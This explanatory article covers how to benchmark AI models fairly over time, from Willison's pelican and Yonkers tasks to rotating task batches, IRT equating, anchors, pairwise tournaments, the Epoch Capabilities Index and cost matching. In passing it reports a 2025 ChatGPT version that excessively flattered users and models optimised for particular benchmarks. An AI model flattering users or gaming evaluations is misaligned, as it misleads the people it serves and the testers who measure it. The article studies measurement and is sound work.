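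This task poses a new kind of problem instead of just replacing the pelican with another animal. The model has to obtain and process map data, build a robot out of city blocks, make it move convincingly and deliver something that runs. Models do this as agents, using tools over many steps, and Willison thinks the pelican test fails to measure that ability.

It also produced a different result. Willison liked GPT-6.2 Astra's pelican very much, but thought that neither Astra nor the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol turned Yonkers into a robot well enough compared with Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. One animation per model isn't enough to show which is better, but the result suggests that the pelican test missed some differences between them.

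The longer task is harder to run fairly. Willison used Google's programming tool for the Gemini models and OpenAI's for the GPT ones, each with its own effort settings, so he was comparing combinations of model and tool. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the tool can matter. Gemini 4 Carbon also needed a second prompt to put everything into a single file. Willison had already published the request several times and given it a tag on his blog by the time he described it as his "most recent benchmark prompt". Yonkers was probably fresh for the models he tested that month, but if it becomes as popular as the pelican it will have the same problem.

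### Polluting the training data

Steve Cosman's mislabelled drawings, such as one of a bear on a snowboard, are meant to spoil the training data instead of changing the prompt. Willison (2026) welcomed this plan in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*.

The drawings would probably do little to stop a lab that wanted to train for the test. A program that compares pictures with captions could filter out the bear, and Chen and colleagues' method of training on a model's own drawings needs no example drawings. If the pollution affected anyone, it would mostly be labs that collect SVG files from the web without checking them carefully, and the test would then favour labs that had prepared for it on purpose.

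The mislabelled files might be more useful for tracing what a model was trained on. If a base model continued the heading "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" with the code for Cosman's bear, that would be good evidence that it had trained on his files or copies of them. This would show how pelican pages get into training data, but it would not make the prompt new again.

### A rotation schedule

One tester could replace the tasks every three months. The schedule below is based on a batch of twelve tasks, two from each of six kinds of problem.

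| When | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Before the first quarter | Writes twelve tasks, has two other people check them, fixes the scoring rules and publishes a hash of everything |
| During the quarter | Gives the whole batch to each new model and to two older ones, four times per task, with the same tools and no web access |
| End of the quarter | Publishes nine tasks with all the results, and keeps back one task from each of three kinds |
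| Second quarter | Drops the other three kinds, adds three new ones, and writes nine tasks to go with the three kept back |
| End of the second quarter | Publishes those three and the other tasks that are finished, keeps back one task from each of the three newest kinds, and repeats the cycle |

The first batch might include drawings with unusual templates, crosswords, sequence puzzles from a private program, small games with unstated rules, questions about papers published that month, and long building tasks like Yonkers. Each kind stays in use for two quarters, slightly longer than ARC-AGI-3 lasted and about as long as one Hacker News reader thought his company's blog posts took to show up in models. The three tasks kept back also act as anchors for comparing one quarter's scores with the next.

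Three models, twelve tasks and four attempts make 144 runs. At the roughly eight cents Castillo paid per drawing, these would cost about $11, but the long building tasks will cost far more and take up most of the budget. A tester short of money should reduce the number of attempts at the building tasks before reducing the number of kinds of task. The pelican can stay outside the batch as a thirteenth task, for the historical record.

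Models come out more often than once a quarter, so some will arrive after the tester has sent the prompts to a rival's model or to an older one from the same company. The tester should record when each prompt first went to each company. If a company releases a new model after that date, the tester should attach a warning like MathArena's to the new model's score until the next batch is ready.

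## How to compare new models with old ones when the tasks change

If a tester changes the tasks every quarter, a higher score alone doesn't show whether the models have improved or the new tasks are easier.

Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers in different years. They often use a formula in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty.

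```
P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))
```

A model solves a task 50% of the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is 1 unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is 1 unit lower.

Suppose an old model solves 50% of the tasks in round one, and a new model solves 73% of those in round two. If the rounds were equally hard, the new model would be 1 unit better. But the old model solves only 27% of the tasks in round two. The old model hasn't changed, so those tasks must be 1 unit harder, and the new model is 2 units better. If the old model had also solved 73%, the new tasks would have been 1 unit easier and the new model no better.

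### Running old models again

An *anchor* is a task or model shared by two rounds of testing, which lets a tester put both sets of scores on one scale. In the example, the old model is the anchor. The tester can also use it to estimate how a model that took only round one would have scored on round two. Suppose a third model solved 38% of round one before its maker withdrew it. That model was about half a unit less able than the anchor, so it would probably have solved about 18% of round two.

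METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, re-ran old models when it changed its tasks in January 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 of the 33 models measured before, and these mostly fell within the old margins of error. METR changed its testing software at the same time, so the re-runs show the combined effect of both changes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old results available alongside the new ones.

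Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its test. If the new version had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, plotting the new results against the old on logarithmic scales would give a line with a slope of 1. Costa estimated a slope of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, a model with four times another's time horizon on the old version would have about 5.3 times on the new one. If a trend line combined old results for old models with new results for new models, part of the speed-up it showed would come from the change in the test.

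A single anchor model can't reveal this kind of stretching because it shows only how far the scale has moved at one point. A weak anchor and a strong one could reveal a large stretch. Costa calculates that a tester would need about 23 to 31 models tested on both sets of tasks to detect a 10% stretch reliably, given the noise and the range of abilities in the existing data. Choosing anchors that cover the whole range from weak to strong would reduce that number.

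Percentages are also a poor scale for measuring progress. Under the formula above, going from 88% to 95% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. When Costa compared six models on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 in raw percentages but 0.98 in the formula's units, so the apparent stretching came almost entirely from the choice of scale.

Some testers check only whether a new version of a test ranks the models in the same order as the old one. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which describes a regularly updated test of models that handle text and images, reports that its update largely preserved the ranking. A stable ranking is reassuring if the aim is to pick the best model, but it doesn't help measure progress, because the ranking would be the same if every model scored 20 points lower on the new version.

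### Keeping some tasks secret

A tester who can't rerun the old models can reuse some of the old tasks. In the rotation schedule described earlier, the tester keeps back three of the twelve tasks and gives them to the next quarter's models along with nine new ones.

Suppose the old model solved 50% of the anchor tasks. The new model solves 88% of them, so it is 2 units better. It solves 73% of the new tasks, so those are 1 unit harder than the anchors. The tester gets the same answer as before without running the old model.

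This method is weak because it uses only three tasks. With four attempts at each, a model gives only twelve answers. Even if those answers were independent, a score of 50% would have a standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) of 14 percentage points. The schedule therefore also includes running two older models on the whole new batch.

Using both methods helps to detect leaks. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one, but has trained on the anchor tasks and solves 73% of them instead of 50%. On the new tasks, which are just as hard, it solves 50%. A tester who trusted the anchors would conclude that the model had gained 1 unit and that the new tasks were 1 unit harder. But the old model also solves 50% of the new tasks, so the two methods disagree by 1 unit, and the tester should suspect the anchors.

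Small changes in the difficulty of individual anchor questions do less harm than leaks. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that it isn't realistic to expect every anchor to stay exactly as hard as it was, and that a valid comparison doesn't require it. If one anchor becomes a little easier and another a little harder, the errors can cancel out. This doesn't happen with leaks, because they all make the anchors look easier.

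Some tasks also make better anchors than others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends two statistics: a question's average score across all models, which shows how hard it is, and the correlation between success on that question and the score on the rest of the test. In the benchmark the paper examines, one question had a correlation of 0.84, while others had correlations near zero or below, which can be a sign of a faulty question. A good anchor has a high correlation and medium difficulty, which leaves the next generation of models room to improve.

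### A separate difficulty for every task

So far each round has had a single difficulty, but a crossword may be much harder than a drawing. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical methods that estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A program starts with rough guesses for both and uses the formula to calculate each model's chance of solving each task. It then adjusts the guesses until the actual results are as probable as possible.

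The models don't all have to take the same tasks. If model A took rounds one and two and model B took rounds two and three, the program can use their scores to compare a model that took only round one with a model that took only round three. Putting scores from different versions of a test on one scale is called *equating*.

The formula uses only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. The tester therefore has to fix one point, for example by setting the ability of one old model to 0.

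Many versions of IRT also give each task a slope for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Slopes make IRT more realistic but require far more data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Metabench, a project that used records from more than 5,000 language models. A blogger with three models and twelve tasks has only 36 model-task pairs from which to estimate three abilities and twelve difficulties, even without slopes. Costa cites simulations in which small or closely clustered groups of models gave unstable results. Someone testing on a small scale should probably estimate just one difficulty per round and use the number of successful attempts at each task, since "three out of four" is more informative than "solved".

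Errors also add up across a chain of comparisons. With one anchor model and 48 independent tasks per round, the estimated change in difficulty between consecutive rounds has a standard error of about 0.4 units. Over eight successive changes, the total standard error grows to more than 1 unit if the tester uses a different anchor for each change, but stays near 0.4 if the same model takes every round, because only its first and last scores matter. That model will eventually fail nearly every task, so the tester should introduce its replacement several rounds before then.

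All of these methods work poorly with scores near 0% or 100%, where large differences in ability produce tiny differences in score. METR has had this problem as models have come to complete most of its tasks. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical analysis lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' estimates less.

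### Willison's pelican tournament

Drawings have no answer key, and it is easier to say which of two is better than to score each one. The Bradley–Terry model, which *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes as a common basis for model rankings, turns these comparisons into ratings. It uses the same formula as before, with another model in place of the task.

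```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill of A − skill of B))
```

Pairwise votes suit changing tasks well because both models in a vote answer the same prompt, so a hard prompt is hard for both. A tester can combine votes on one quarter's pelican prompts with votes on the next quarter's crossword prompts, as long as some models took part in both.

Willison's tournament in June 2025 shows how cheaply someone can do this.

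1. He had Claude write a web page that shows two drawings side by side, and used his own screenshot tool to save each pairing as a picture.
2. He sent each picture to GPT-4.1 Mini, which chose the left or right drawing and gave a reason.
3. He turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

Elo ratings change after each match, according to how surprising the result is.

```
expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))
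new rating      = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)
```

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K controls how much ratings change after each comparison. If K is 32 and a drawing rated 1700 is compared with one rated 1500, the higher-rated drawing has an expected result of 0.76. It therefore gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses.

Willison mentioned 500 pairings in his talk, while his written version gives 560 pairings of 34 drawings, one short of every possible pair. A Hacker News reader pointed out that Elo's dependence on the order of the matches only adds noise here. Chess players improve or decline, so their recent games should count for more, but a drawing stays the same. When every drawing is compared with every other once, counting wins gives a better ranking than Elo. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once gives the same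 order and also works when some pairings are missing.

The tournament was more a ranking of drawings than of models, because a lucky drawing could win most of its 33 matches even if the same model's next one would be poor. Willison thought the judge did quite well, but said he should probably repeat the exercise with a better one. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, a summary on the conference's website, also warns that the ranking depends on the judge and the choice of pairings. Showing the judge each pair twice, with the sides swapped, would guard against a preference for one side.

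Willison later considered a larger tournament with ten drawings per model. A judge would choose each model's best drawing, and three judges from different model families would vote on each match. Using several judges is a good idea, but entering only the best drawing favours erratic models. If the aim is to measure what a user can expect from one request, all ten drawings should compete.

Pairwise votes poorly measure the gap between very unequal models. If a 2026 model beats a 2024 model in all 48 matches, the rating formula sets no upper limit on the gap between them. The tester needs models released between the two that win some matches and lose others. Willison has kept the old drawings for the pelican prompt, so no new ones are needed there, but someone has to run the old models on any fresh prompt.

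### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most ambitious attempt to compare old and new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which treats whole benchmarks the way IRT treats single questions. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

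```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

Overlap between benchmarks lets us compare models that nobody has tested on the same one. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and a strong recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so neither test can separate models at both ends of the range. But models from the years in between have scores on several tests of intermediate difficulty, and those scores connect the two ends.

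Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an earlier set of puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 points.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

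If a model gains 33 percentage points on WeirdML, it has therefore improved much more than one that gains 33 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's index can change slightly without new tests of that model, because each update re-estimates all the numbers. Anyone who quotes an index value should therefore give its date.

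A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index left out models from before 2023. The reader argued that including older, saturated benchmarks would show whether the method would still work once today's benchmarks are saturated too. Epoch AI has added some older benchmarks, but it takes their scores from developers' own reports, which may be selective.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe everything a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. For the pelican test, these gaps would be more useful than the index. A tester could convert Castillo's ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, add them as another benchmark and see which labs' models draw better than their general capability predicts.

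The method has two weaknesses that matter for fresh tasks. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. Splitting a benchmark in two also doubles its influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, which would stop ten sets of animal drawings from outweighing one set of crosswords.

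The index doesn't solve the problem of training on tests either. Epoch AI accepts that the index will overestimate some models because their developers have optimised them for certain benchmarks. A small batch of fresh tasks is a useful check on the index, which can in turn show whether the batch ranks models in a very odd order.

### The same conditions for every model

None of these methods can correct for a new model that had better tools or more time than the old one. For example, in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, the software developer Robert Glaser (2025) let models look at their pelican drawings and revise them, which he contrasts with Willison's usual method of giving the model one attempt and no tools. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, noted that after four rounds Claude Opus 4.1 had added pedals, more spokes, a water bottle and a basket of fish. Comparing that drawing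 with another model's first attempt would measure the effect of the extra rounds as well as the difference between the models.

The same judge should also score both the old and new models. Costa cites research in which the same answers received different scores when the judge changed. A tester can save every drawing and have the current judge score the old and new ones together, with people checking a sample in case the judge is out of date.

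The number of tasks matters more than most informal tests allow for. If a model solves half of 48 independent tasks, the standard error is

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 48) = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points
```

The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so the scores would have to be about 20 points apart before the tester could be fairly confident that one model was better.

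Trying each task several times helps, but using the extra attempts on new tasks helps more. The table is based on the assumption that half of the variation in a model's results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck on each attempt.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error of a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14 points |
| 12 | 4 | 11 points |
| 48 | 1 | 7 points |
| 48 | 4 | 6 points |

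Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison much more precise. With twelve tasks and four attempts at each, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 16 points if they take different batches, but 7 points if they take the same batch and the same tasks are hard for both.

The tester should count every attempt, because keeping only the best one inflates the score. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on pairwise votes. If 27 equally good variants each took a 48-task test, the highest score would be about 14 percentage points above their true level by luck alone.

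Reasoning effort is the hardest condition to match. Willison ran the pelican prompt on Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its settings.

| Setting | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | 10 cents |
| medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | 10 cents |
| high | 2,612 | 30 seconds | 13 cents |
| xhigh | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 |
| max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 |

The model appears to have skipped reasoning at both low and medium, so switching between them made no difference. Between high and xhigh, the cost rose fourteenfold. Matching setting names across companies doesn't help much, because the same name can mean very different amounts of work. In Willison's November grids, drawing a pelican at "high" cost 2.4 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and 20.3 cents with Gemini 4 Carbon.

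It makes more sense to match the cost. The following pelicans all cost between 11 and 14 cents.

| Model | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 11.0 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | high | 11.6 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | medium | 11.8 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high | 13.1 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 13.7 cents |

Because prices change, the tester should record the date, the number of tokens and the time taken as well as the cost. For example, Google scheduled Carbon's price to double on 1 December, which would make the same drawing cost 22 cents.

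Most models from 2024 have no effort setting, and a tester can't usefully spend $3.30 on one of their drawings. It is better to run the new model at two or three budgets, including one close to what the old model costs. The low-budget comparison shows how much more a user now gets for the same money, and the high-budget one shows what the new model can do when money matters less. A tester could instead have an old model draw 330 pelicans at a cent each and have a judge pick the best, but the result would depend heavily on the judge.

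### Models that have gone or changed

Companies sometimes withdraw models quickly. Willison noted in his June 2025 talk that OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4.5 six weeks after releasing it. The best protection is to use anchors that anyone can download and keep. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, runs on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory, though Willison couldn't run anything else alongside it.

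Costa recommends a permanent panel of downloadable models that testers re-run each time the test changes. METR had measured 26 of the 62 models in Costa's sample, and none of those 26 could be downloaded. If the companies withdraw them, nobody will be able to run them on a new version of the test.

A downloadable panel will usually be weaker than the best commercial models, so the tester should run each commercial model on the same batch as the panel while that model is still available. Once a model is withdrawn, the tester can use the panel to estimate its score on later batches, as with the third model in the example above. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) tries to use the characteristics of questions to predict a model's results on ones it never received. The paper treats prediction for a different kind of task as the harder case, and a tester who keeps inventing new kinds of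 problem will face that case most often. A predicted score is better than a missing one, but the tester should label it as an estimate.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. The company first changed the model's hidden instructions, then restored the previous version. People who tested ChatGPT a few weeks apart may therefore have tested different systems. Testers can avoid some of these changes by using dated versions through the developer interface, where companies offer them.

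Testers can also repeat a few secret tasks at the start of each round, on both the commercial model and a downloaded one. If only the commercial model's score changes, the company has probably altered it, and testers should treat it as a new model. If both scores change, the judge or the software is a more likely cause. With twelve tasks and four attempts, testers can detect only changes of about 14 points or more.

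### Tools and training dates

An animation like Willison's walking city requires a model to fetch map data, write files and run code. Willison said in 2025 that models had been able to use tools for a couple of years but had become really good at it only in the previous six months. An older model may fail such a task because it can't use the tools, even if it could have written much of the animation.

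*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) suggests separating comparisons of models from comparisons of complete systems. To compare models, the tester gives them all the same simple set-up, puts the map data in the prompt and asks for the whole program in one reply. To compare systems, the tester lets each model use the best tools available for it. Comparing systems may be closer to what users care about, but a better result doesn't prove that the model itself has improved.

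An old model may fail every task in a batch. If it solves none of 48 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, so the result gives only a minimum for the gap between the old and new models. The batch should include a few tasks easy enough for the old model to solve.

A comparison can also be unfair because the models finished training at different times. A task published in March is fresh for a model that finished training in January, but a model that finished in June may have been trained on it, which would favour the newer model. Testers can avoid this by writing the tasks after the newest model has finished training, so that they are fresh for the older models too. If a still newer model arrives later, testers should compare it with the others using tasks that have stayed secret.

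A fresh task can still favour the newer model if it depends on recent events. For example, a crossword written in December 2026 might have a clue about GPT-6. A model trained in 2024 would lack the information to solve it, however good it is at crosswords. The tester can put recent facts in the prompt or leave them out of the puzzle, unless the test is meant to measure knowledge of 2026.
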